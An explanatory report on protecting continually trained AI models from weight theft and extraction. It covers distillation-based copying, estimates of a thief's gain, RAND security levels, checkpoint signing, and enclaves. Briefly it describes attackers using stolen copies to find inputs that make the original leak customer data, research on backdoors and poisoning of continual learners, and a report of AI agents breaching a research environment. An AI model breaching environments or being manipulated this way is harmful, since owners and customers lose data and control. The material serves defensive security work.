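# Protecting continually trained AI models from theft

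## What continual learning is and how a model can be stolen

An AI model is in practice a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it. Most developers finish training a model before they release it, but some keep training it for months or years afterwards on the data that its use produces. This is called continual learning. Model theft is copying a model without its owner's permission. A thief can take the file or train an imitation on the model's answers. Defences exist against both, but many are designed for a model that doesn't change after release, and a continually trained model may change every week.

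A hypothetical company, similar to real ones, sells accounting software and uses an AI model to answer its customers' questions. Two years ago, its engineers downloaded an open-weights language model, meaning one whose developer publishes the model file for others to use. They trained it on several years of old support tickets and deployed it. Every Monday night since then, they have trained it again on the past week's tickets, for a total of 104 updates.

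The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180 and 0.191 as examples. Even a specialist would struggle to tell from the weights what the model does. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another, and training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs become useful. If the support model has 14 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 28 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

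A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The company saves one every Monday so it can go back if an update turns out badly, and it now has 105, counting the one it started with. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller or more specific dataset. The engineers' first round of training on the old tickets and each weekly round since are both fine-tuning. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells software for this kind of updating, describes how a support model learns from tickets: when a human agent edits a suggested reply, the edit shows which answer people prefer, and a ticket that the customer reopens counts as a failure.

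A model that isn't updated gets worse at its job as products and customers change. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs.

Updating a model can also make it forget, because new training changes the same weights that store what it learned earlier. Suppose that for three weeks nearly every ticket concerns a new tax form and none concerns payroll. After three updates, the model answers questions about the form well but has become worse at payroll questions. This loss of earlier learning when a model trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first observed it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still occurs in large language models.

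One remedy is to mix old tickets in with the new ones, but then the company has to keep the old tickets. In high-volume manufacturing, machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used maintenance data from Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods, which aim to take in new configurations without losing the old ones, improved cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives tested. In a factory like that, some of what the model has learned may survive only in its weights, which is one reason a rival might prefer to copy the model rather than train one.

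### Three things that people call continual learning

Periodic retraining or fine-tuning is the simplest of them. In Snowflake's example, the system sits idle for a week, starts a training job on Monday night and produces a candidate model several hours later. The candidate replaces the model in service only if it passes the company's tests. Snowflake calls this continuous training and reserves "continual learning" for a single model that learns from new data in sequence while trying to keep what it learned before.

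The support model could fall on either side of that distinction. If the engineers start each Monday from the previous Monday's weights, every version descends from the one before it, and forgetting is a constant risk. If they instead retrain the original open-weights model each time on all the tickets so far, forgetting is much less of a worry, and every version descends directly from that original model. The difference matters later to an owner who wants to show that a suspect model descends from a particular version. In this example, the engineers start from the previous Monday's weights.

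A real example is Apex, the model behind Intercom's automated customer-service agent, Fin. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), Apex was running practically all of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations by late March, when Fin was resolving almost two million customer issues a week. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) reports that Intercom built Apex by further training an unnamed open-weights model on proprietary data. The company says that the next version, Apex 2.0, has a stronger base model and new training data, and that its models train on past customer interactions with identifying details removed. This is periodic retraining, and the stronger base model suggests that Apex 2.0 may not have been trained from Apex 1.0's weights. Most of these details come from the company.

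Continual learning can also refer to keeping the main weights fixed and changing something around them, such as a small add-on module. The best-known technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a few extra ones that adjust them. For a table of weights W with d rows and d columns, LoRA trains two narrow tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns), and the model then runs on W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Transformer compares the memory such a module needs to that of a short phone video, and adds that the method suits small changes better than large new skills. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adjust Gemini models with LoRA.

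Stored memory involves no training. The software saves past conversations or documents in a database, looks up the relevant ones when a question arrives and gives them to the model along with the question. Chatbots recall a user's name this way. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning for language models as a problem of managing context, the text available to the model as it answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes stored memory, because the weights don't change. An owner can delete a bad document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of theft. Under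 it, continual learning is training that continues after deployment, so that the weights keep changing as new data or tasks arrive. A LoRA module qualifies if its own weights keep changing.

Among the companies mentioned so far, Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone furthest in updating a model's weights from use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to rewards. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' work with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights accordingly and deploys the new checkpoint if tests show no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours, so two years of continuous training would produce about 3,500 checkpoints.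 Cursor also uses accepted and rejected suggestions to improve Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day.

Even Composer is a fixed file between deployments, with a round of testing before each new one, so it differs from periodic fine-tuning mainly in speed and the source of its training signal. Large general-purpose models have moved less toward continual learning. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described them as frozen while they serve users, with updates in separate, controlled phases, and judged that continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for frontier models.

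### What there is to steal

After two years the accounting company owns a good deal more than one file. A thief could take:

- the current weights, which are the whole model as of this week;
- old checkpoints, some of them on backup drives and test machines, where last month's version lacks only the latest four updates;
- update files, which record only the difference between one version and the next, and which the company sends to its servers abroad to save bandwidth;
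- stored memory, here a database of customers' past conversations and of internal notes on known bugs;
- training data, meaning the tickets, the agents' edits and the record of which answers failed;
- know-how, such as which tickets to leave out, how much old material to mix in and which tests a new version must pass.

The update files are easy to underrate, but a thief can use them to reconstruct the current model. If θ is the weights of the public model the engineers started from, Δ₀ is the change from the first fine-tuning, and Δ₁ to Δ₁₀₄ are the weekly changes, then the current weights are θ + Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ₁₀₄. A thief who has the checkpoint from week 80 and the 24 update files that followed can add them up to get this week's model. Since anyone can download θ, a thief with a complete set of update files can compute the current weights without stealing a full checkpoint.

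The same reasoning applies to a LoRA module, but the module's value to a thief depends on the model it sits on. If that model is public, the one small file contains everything the company added to the weights. If the model is closed, as Gemini is, the module is of little use without the underlying weights. If the system learns only by storing memories, the valuable object is a database, and protecting it is ordinary data security.

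Know-how is harder to steal, and Intercom regards something close to it as its real advantage. The company claims in its announcement that even an elite team could not replicate Apex without Intercom's own evaluations, which draw on billions of data points from customer-service interactions. Intercom has a commercial interest in saying this, but if it is right, a thief who takes only the weights gets a model that works today but can't improve it at the same rate.

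### Two routes to a copy

In weight theft, an intruder or an insider copies the model's weight files. In extraction, an attacker without access to the weights uses the model's answers to queries to build a copy of its abilities. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the original the target model and the imitation the substitute model. The two routes compare as follows for the support model.

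| | Weight theft | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Access to a machine that stores or runs the model, and hardware to run the copy | The ability to put many questions to the model, for instance through a customer account, and another model to train |
| What the attacker gets | The weights, with every ability the model has, including those that customers never see | A substitute that imitates the answers the attacker collected |
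| How exact the copy is | Identical, number for number | Approximate, and usually weakest on topics the attacker did not ask about |
| What the next weekly update does | Leaves the copy one version behind, unless the thief also gets the update file | Changes the target while the attacker is still collecting answers |

In model extraction, how closely the substitute matches the target is usually called fidelity. It is easiest to compute when the model chooses from a fixed list. Suppose the support model also sorts tickets by department. If the substitute sends 930 out of 1,000 test tickets to the same department as the original, its fidelity on that task is 93%. Fidelity differs from quality, because a faithful copy also repeats the original's mistakes. Fidelity is harder to measure for free-text answers, because two replies can differ in every sentence and still give the customer the same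 correct advice.

Attackers usually extract language models by distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is common and legitimate when the owner of the original model agrees to it, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version. The copying campaigns that came to light in 2026 used it without permission. The training step is the same in both cases, so a defender cannot tell permitted use from forbidden use by the technique alone.

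Security researchers also distinguish the two positions by how much the attacker can see. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the model's internal structure, and a white-box attacker knows all of it. Extraction typically starts from the black-box position. A thief who steals the weights immediately has white-box access and can inspect the model, fine-tune it further or try to remove whatever protection its owner built in. The division is not exact, since Zhao and colleagues also count as extraction some attacks on small devices that exploit electromagnetic signals or the timing of memory access. These attacks require access to the hardware as well as the model's answers.

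A successful extraction can also help an attacker recover training data, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), which cites early work on extraction by Tramèr and colleagues (2016). For the accounting company, that data would be customers' tickets, so a rival that copied the model could also compromise customers' privacy.

Weekly updates affect the two routes differently. A stolen file remains a complete, working model, but it starts to go out of date immediately. An extractor who collects answers for ten weeks is querying ten successive versions, so the substitute becomes a blend of them. The more the answers change between versions, the worse the substitute will be. If most updates change answers on only a few topics, the blend will be nearly as good as a copy of any single version.

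### What the owner can try to do

The company's first aim is to prevent copying. It can limit which people and programs may read the weight files, and it can run the model inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's operator. Before it releases the weights to a remote server, it can require attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from the hardware of which software the server is running. These measures do not stop extraction, which requires only the model's answers. To prevent extraction, the company must restrict who can query the model and how much each answer reveals.

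Prevention sometimes fails, so the company also wants to detect copying while it is happening or soon after. An unusual transfer of 28 gigabytes may reveal that someone is stealing the weights, but someone extracting the model through queries looks more like a very busy customer.

The company can try to make a stolen copy useless by locking the model. It changes the weights so that the model works badly until someone restores certain secret values, which serve as the key. This protects the file, but it doesn't stop an attacker from training a substitute on the model's answers, because customers receive those answers from the unlocked model.

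The remaining aim is to prove where a copy came from. Suppose a competitor launches a support assistant that makes the same odd mistakes about a tax form as the company's own assistant. If the company trained or wrote a secret signal, called a watermark, into its model beforehand, it can look for that signal in the competitor's model. It can also compare the models using a fingerprint, which consists of traits its model has without anyone adding them for identification. In either case, the company is trying to establish the suspect model's lineage, the chain of models from which it was derived by further training, merging or compression.

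Each of these aims has to hold for the newest version as well as the first. The access rules have to cover a new checkpoint and a new update file every Monday. An alarm that compares today's queries with normal use needs an up-to-date baseline. The lock has to let the engineers keep training the model, and any watermark they wrote into the weights two years ago has to remain detectable after 104 rounds of fine-tuning.

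## Estimating what a long-trained model is worth to a thief

Before the accounting company decides how much to spend on protecting its support model, it needs a rough figure for what the model is worth to someone who steals it. Three amounts of money are easy to confuse:

- the owner's spending, meaning everything the company has paid to build and update the model;
- the rebuild cost, meaning what a rival would pay to produce an equally good model without access to this one's weights;
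- the thief's gain, meaning what the thief earns or saves by using the copy, beyond what it could have managed without one.

The owner's spending is the easiest measure of a model's worth to look up, but the least informative. If each Monday's update costs the company $500 in rented computing, the 104 updates have cost $52,000, but a competitor without the two years of tickets could not reproduce them at that price. Another company might spend $50 million on a model no better than one anyone can download, and a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The gain also depends on who the thief is. A rival accounting firm could use the support model the next day, but credit-card fraudsters would have little use for it because they have no customers asking about payroll.

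The cost of rebuilding a model limits what a thief gains by stealing it. If a rival could have an equally good model next week for $3 million, stealing one saves it about $3 million, however much the owner paid.

### What frontier training and research cost

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. By these estimates, which are substantially uncertain, the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

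Developers spend far more on the research leading up to such a run than on the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs were also a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese developers, at 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai.

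More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a public share offering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing for all purposes in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion on research computing and a further $2.9 billion on staff.

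These totals overstate the cost of rebuilding one model because they include failed experiments, many of which a rival could skip if it already knew which ideas work. With OpenAI's 2024 figures, a perfectly informed rival would pay closer to $500 million than $5 billion, and even less for a single model, because the $500 million covered several. Rivals learn from publications, rumours and studying how a released model behaves. If this saves them much, followers should spend a larger share of their research budgets on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly do so, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

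Distillation can lower the rebuild cost further. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), competitors can use it to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. Anthropic was describing the copying of its own models and has an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but it is uncontroversial that copying a capability costs less than developing it first. A rival that can copy capabilities cheaply has less reason to steal the weights.

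### How value builds up

A model that keeps learning can become expensive to rebuild even if each update is cheap. Every weekly run trains it on tickets that outsiders have never seen. The company collected those tickets over two years of tax seasons because it had customers and a working assistant, and a rival can't buy the same data from a supplier.

The human agents' corrections are particularly valuable because each one responds to a mistake by a particular version of the model. If the week-30 version confuses two tax forms and agents correct it 40 times, the week-31 update can fix the confusion. A rival starting today has to deploy its own model to customers and wait for someone to correct its mistakes.

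Even the owner may be unable to repeat some of the training. If the company deletes tickets after 12 months to protect its customers' privacy, the first year's tickets survive only through their effect on the weights. Retraining the original open-weights model on the remaining tickets would produce a different model, because half the data is missing and the order of training has changed.

Some evidence suggests that a rival might not be able to make up for missing specialised data by renting more chips. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "asset gain" for what a model gains from restricted assets such as classified data or government expertise. They cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computing would have. However, that result is for particular tasks, and they caution that the gain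 from restricted assets is very hard to estimate. Support tickets are also very different from classified data.

The 104 updates don't all add equal value. Later tickets repeat earlier ones, the model forgets some lessons, and what it learned about last year's tax form goes out of date. Some of the ability customers see in the model also comes from separate software that looks up their accounts and checks the model's answers. A thief who takes only the weight file has to recreate that software.

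### How fast rivals catch up

The case against a high valuation is that general ability, meaning what a model can do for any user, loses value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

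A thief who steals a leading closed model for its general ability therefore has about four months, on average, before anyone can download an equally good one. Open models have also become useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models, can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

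Rivals can also narrow the gap without a better model by using more computation on each answer. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. If developers of open models tune them to well-known public tests, the lag in everyday work may also be longer than the index suggests.

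The accounting company's model started from open weights that anyone can download, so almost all of a thief's gain has to come from what the company added, not from the model's general ability. A company that trains its own closed model could lose both kinds of value.

### A worked estimate

The estimate below is for a hypothetical closed model that is among the best available and has also spent two years learning from private data. All its inputs are assumptions, including the four-month figure, which is Epoch AI's average applied to a single model.

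| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| What general ability is worth to the thief at the time of the theft | $10 million a month |
| How long until open models match the copy | 4 months, with the worth falling in a straight line to zero |
| What private learned knowledge is worth at the time of the theft | $2 million a month |
| How fast private knowledge loses value | 5% a month |
| How long the thief can use the copy | 24 months |

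The graph of general ability's monthly value over time is a triangle 4 months long and $10 million a month high, so the total value is ½ × 10 × 4 = $20 million.

Private knowledge brings in $2 million in the first month, $1.9 million in the second and about $0.6 million in the last. The sum over 24 months is

2 × (1 − 0.95²⁴) / 0.05 ≈ $28 million.

Private knowledge starts at a fifth of the monthly worth but has the higher total because it lasts longer. The result is sensitive to the inputs, as the next table shows.

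| Change to one assumed input | General ability | Private knowledge | Worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $28m | Private knowledge |
| Open models catch up in 3 months | $15m | $28m | Private knowledge |
| Open models catch up in 6 months | $30m | $28m | General ability |
| Private knowledge loses 10% a month | $20m | $18m | General ability |
| The thief can use the copy for only 12 months | $20m | $18m | General ability |
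| Private knowledge is worth $1 million a month | $20m | $14m | General ability |

With the other inputs unchanged, the ranking reverses if open models take longer than about 5.7 months to catch up, if private knowledge loses more than about 9% of its value a month, or if the thief has to stop using the copy within about 13 months, for example because of a court order. The six-month row probably applies to a thief who wants the model for its hacking skills, because open models take longer to catch up in cyber capabilities.

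The $2 million is the hardest input to justify. Much of what a support model learns concerns one company's products, and a rival with different menus and error messages can't use it. Knowledge of how small businesses get payroll tax wrong would be much more useful to that rival. An owner could get a first estimate by comparing the current model with the public model it started from on questions a competitor's customers would ask, since only improvement on those questions is worth anything to the competitor.

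The totals also leave out the thief's spending on hardware and engineers, the risk of prosecution, and cheaper ways to get the same abilities. If a rival could immediately distil an equally good general model for $8 million, stealing the general ability would save it $8 million, so the $20 million would overstate its gain. Distillation reproduces private knowledge less well when the attacker doesn't know which questions to ask.

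### Whether a stolen checkpoint goes stale

Continual learning may not be enough to protect a model from theft. Even if the owner keeps improving the original and the thief's copy stays the same, people may still want the copy.

This works for general ability if the owner also keeps pace with the frontier. Suppose the thief in the worked example finds a two-month-old checkpoint on a backup drive. Its general ability is now worth $5 million a month and has two months left, which gives ½ × 5 × 2 = $5 million, a quarter of the original figure. Its private knowledge has had only two months of 5% decay and is still worth about $26 million. An old backup therefore needs nearly as much protection as the current model when most of the value comes from private knowledge.

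Research on small networks also suggests that old checkpoints keep much of what matters. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, trained an image-recognition network on five tasks in sequence, using a method designed to limit forgetting. After the first task, they selected 200 units that were important for that task and 200 others at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important units changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random units by 0.36. The network was tiny compared with a large language model, so the result may well not carry over. If it does, a year-old checkpoint lacks what the model learned most recently but shares most of what the current model uses for older tasks.

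The thief can also keep training the copy. In the worked example, private knowledge would bring in $48 million over 24 months if it didn't decay, so staleness costs a thief who only runs the copy about $20 million. If the thief has its own customers and spends $0.3 million a month on updates that keep the knowledge fully current, it gains 24 × (2 − 0.3), or about $41 million. Further training therefore recovers more than half of the loss from staleness.

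Keeping a stolen copy current isn't easy, though. Training only on the thief's own tickets risks catastrophic forgetting, and the thief lacks both the old data to prevent it and the owner's tests to detect it. This is a good reason to store training data and tests separately from the weights, under different access rules, because an intruder who gets all three can continue training from almost the point the owner had reached.

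Staleness gives no protection while the intruder still has access, because each new update file can be used to keep the copy current. On balance, continual learning makes theft a greater threat when the likely thief is a competitor in the same business. It offers more protection against a thief who has no data to train on and whose customers can compare the copy with the original.

### Stealing a copy to attack the original

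Some thieves want a copy of the model to practise attacks on, rather than to sell its services. With the weights on their own machines, they can try millions of inputs, unseen by the owner, until they find some that make the model misbehave. They then use those inputs on the original. They might try to make the support model reveal another customer's details or wrongly approve a refund.

This danger depends on what the original can reach and what it has permission to do, so the copy's market price is a poor measure of it. The copy doesn't have to be current. An input that worked on last month's checkpoint has a fair chance of working today if the relevant weights have barely changed, although the attacker can't be sure without trying it.

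An attacker can also influence later versions of a model that trains on its users' data. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) showed on small image datasets that manipulated training data can stop a continual learner from learning later material, and four of the paper's six methods require a copy of the model. A theft could therefore be a first step towards sabotage, and the accounting company should include the cost of that sabotage in its estimate.

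### Which attackers to plan for and how much protection to buy

The thief's gain gives a rough limit on what a thief motivated by money will spend. In the worked example, the gain is about $48 million, the sum of the two parts. If we assume an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, the attacker breaks even by spending about $4.8 million. That would pay for a skilled team or a very large bribe, so the owner has to plan for both.

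If the support model's private knowledge is worth $10,000 a month to a competitor and loses value at the same rate, the gain is about $142,000 and the break-even budget is about $14,000. The company should worry first about a departing engineer with a memory stick, and about a backup drive that anyone in the office can read.

Such budgets don't apply to governments, which may want a model for military or intelligence reasons, or to attackers who want to harm the owner. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic names threats including nation-states, insiders, people who seek jobs under a false identity, and outsiders who put pressure on its employees. A developer of frontier models has to plan for all of these, and published security levels sort defences by the kind of attacker they should stop.

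The amount worth spending on protection depends on the owner's loss, which can be much larger than the thief's gain. For example, a thief who publishes the weights earns nothing but may eliminate most of the owner's advantage. If L is the loss from a theft and a measure lowers the probability of theft from p₀ to p₁, the measure is worth buying when it costs less than (p₀ − p₁) × L. With an assumed loss of $60 million, a measure that cuts the risk over two years from 10% to 4% is worth up to $3.6 million. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so the owner should check whether doubling or halving them changes the decision.

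Delay is also a cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic put off training a new frontier base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against weight theft. The company told investors that such pauses can delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Open models are only about four months behind, so a month's delay gives up a considerable part of the lead.

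Some of the work of protecting a continually trained model must be repeated with every update. A security check that takes an engineer one hour per release takes 104 hours over two years of weekly updates. A company that released a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, would need about 3,500 hours for the same check over the same period, and would have to automate it.

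## Protecting the weights while they keep changing

An owner can roughly predict a thief's attacks from the thief's budget. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, provides the best-known scale for matching defences to attackers. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of the same-numbered class and below.

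| Level | Attacker it should stop | Most that attacker puts into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
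| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Judged by budget alone, a competitor willing to spend $14,000 to steal the accounting company's support model is just above the second class, and a thief willing to spend $4.8 million to steal a frontier model is in the fourth. But budget is a poor measure of the threat from insiders, because an engineer who already has permission to read the weights needs only a memory stick to steal them. RAND puts insiders in the third class, so the accounting company needs some SL3 controls on its own staff, even if no outsider would spend $1 million to get in.

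The RAND team found 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The team estimated how feasible each one would be for each class of attacker. A company that blocks 37 of them can still lose its weights through the one it missed, such as a backup drive left in an unlocked cupboard.

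RAND's main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access the weights. Both are harder to follow when a new version appears every week.

### Newer versions of the scale, and what developers claim

Later work has mostly concerned the top of the scale and the assets the scale left out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins to turn the highest level into specific requirements, and argues that AI data centres need standards that can be updated and still let researchers work. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national programme to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

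RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same method to know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. An owner can guard weights in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that laboratories don't publicly state which RAND security level they meet, and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

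Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put its "AI Safety Level 3" protections into effect. They included more than 100 security controls, among them two-person authorisation for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. This is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's similarly named SL3, and Anthropic did not promise that it would withstand state programmes aimed specifically at the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does use RAND's levels, but as recommendations for models that reach certain capability thresholds, so outsiders can't infer from it which level Google's systems meet today.

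In August 2026, OpenAI described its security measures without naming a RAND level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. AI tools check code changes, sort almost all initial security alerts and search the company's systems for possible attack paths, such as excessive permissions. These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't convert them into a RAND level, so a customer or investor who wants to judge a developer's security has to ask about individual controls.

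### One Monday update, step by step

For update number 105, the accounting company's engineers rent a training cluster, keep two sets of backups, test on a separate machine and answer customers from three servers, two of them abroad.

The training job starts at ten on Monday night, reads last week's checkpoint and the week's tickets, and writes a new checkpoint when it finishes. While it runs, anyone who can administer the cluster or change the training script can copy the weights. The remedy is least access, which means giving each person and program only the permissions needed for the task. The job's account can read one checkpoint and one folder of tickets, write to one other folder, and connect to nothing outside the cluster. Engineers can follow the job's progress from logs and test scores without access to the weight file.

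The script needs as much protection as the file, because one added line could send the weights elsewhere. The company therefore requires a second engineer to review and approve any change before the cluster will run it. This also protects honest engineers, because an intruder who takes over one of their accounts still can't change the script alone.

At two in the morning, the job saves the new checkpoint and a separate program signs it. The program computes a hash of the whole file, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. It then signs the hash, the version number and the previous checkpoint's hash with a private key kept in dedicated hardware. Each server holds the matching public key, checks the signature before loading the file and rejects any version older than the one it is running. A manager can authorise an exception if the engineers have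 to go back to an earlier version.

A signature stops an intruder from replacing the checkpoint with a sabotaged version, which is a greater danger for a model that is routinely replaced every week. It doesn't prevent copying, but the chain of signed hashes can support training records if the company later has to prove where a suspect model came from.

Next, the new version goes to the test machine. Test machines hold the same weights as the servers customers use, but they often get less attention. The testers only need to send questions and read answers, so the company gives them a connection to the running model but no access to the weight file.

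The backup system then makes its two copies. The company encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key before it leaves the cluster and stores the keys elsewhere. The backup provider's staff can then move and restore files they can't read, and a thief who steals a drive gets 28 gigabytes of unreadable data. Releasing a key takes two people, which is a small burden because the company rarely restores a backup.

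On Tuesday morning, two people compare the test results and the hash with the release record and approve the update. The company then sends an encrypted update file to each of the three known servers and nowhere else. We assume the file is compressed to 2 gigabytes.

All other outgoing traffic from the cluster can be much slower. The table shows how long different files would take to leave if the company limited it to one megabit per second. The sizes of the last two files are assumptions.

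| File | Size | Time to copy out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the support model | 28 GB | 2.6 days |
| Weekly update file | 2 GB | 4.4 hours |
| LoRA module | 50 MB | Under 7 minutes |
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | 185 days |

A limit on outgoing data gives a model's owner more time to notice a theft the larger the model is, from about two days for a small model to months for a very large one. It gives almost no protection to a small add-on module, which a thief could copy out in minutes. A company that adapts its model through such modules has to rely much more on access rules and encryption.

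Regular updates also make an alarm harder to set. If the cluster never sent large files, the alarm could flag any large transfer. This cluster sends them every Tuesday, so the alarm has to check the destination, the sending account and whether the two approvers released that particular file.

### Copies and permissions that accumulate

If the company had stopped training after its first release, it would have seven copies of one checkpoint: one on the cluster, two in backups, one on the test machine and three on the servers. If it instead keeps every weekly version on the cluster, in both backups and on the test machine, it has 4 × 105 = 420 stored copies before update 105, plus the three on the servers. An old version may be nearly as valuable to a competitor as the current one, since private knowledge goes out of date slowly.

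The company could instead keep the last four versions and one from each of the eight quarters, for a maximum of 12. With two backups of each, plus the current version on the cluster, the test machine and the three servers, that makes 29 copies. A few old versions are worth keeping because the company may discover months later that an update was bad, and because old checkpoints can help prove ownership, but there is little reason to keep all 105.

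Deletion has to include the update files, because anyone who has them can rebuild a deleted checkpoint by adding an update to the version before it or subtracting updates from the current weights. Deletion is easier if each checkpoint has its own encryption key. The company can then destroy the key for week 52, which makes every encrypted copy of that checkpoint unreadable, including any on a forgotten drive.

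Permission to change a model is harder to remove when the model is continually trained. After releasing a fixed model, its owner can withdraw everyone's permission to write to the model store. The accounting company has to let some program write a new version every week, and the program that distributes updates needs access to every server. An intruder who takes over both programs gets each new version as soon as it exists.

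The company can reduce this danger by separating training from deployment. The training account can write a candidate but can't deploy it, while the deployment account can read signed versions but can't create them. Each account's credentials can also expire. If the training account works for only six hours a week, it is usable less than 4% of the time.

Cursor's five-hour cycle allows no such gap. Two-person approval for every checkpoint would also mean about 3,500 decisions in two years, and people who approve something five times a day soon stop reading what they approve. At that pace, it makes more sense for two people to approve every change to the training code and release tests, and for software to release any checkpoint that the approved code produced and that passed the tests. The owner must then be especially careful about who can change the code and tests.

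### Enclaves and attestation

Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them before calculating with them. On an ordinary rented server, whoever controls the operating system can usually read the decrypted weights from memory, but an enclave prevents this.

The accounting company still has to know that the server abroad really has an enclave and that the enclave is running the right software. Attestation provides the evidence:

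1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads into the enclave. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the enclave's new public key and a random number that the company has just sent.
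4. The company's key server checks the signature, confirms that the measurement is on its list of approved software and makes sure that the random number is the one it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, uses the same idea to protect users' data. The phone requests a server's attestation and checks that the measured software appears in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't change old ones without detection. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. Apple designed these servers without remote login for administrators and without storage that would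 keep a request after answering it. To protect weights, the model's owner would check the server instead, and then release the key to the weights.

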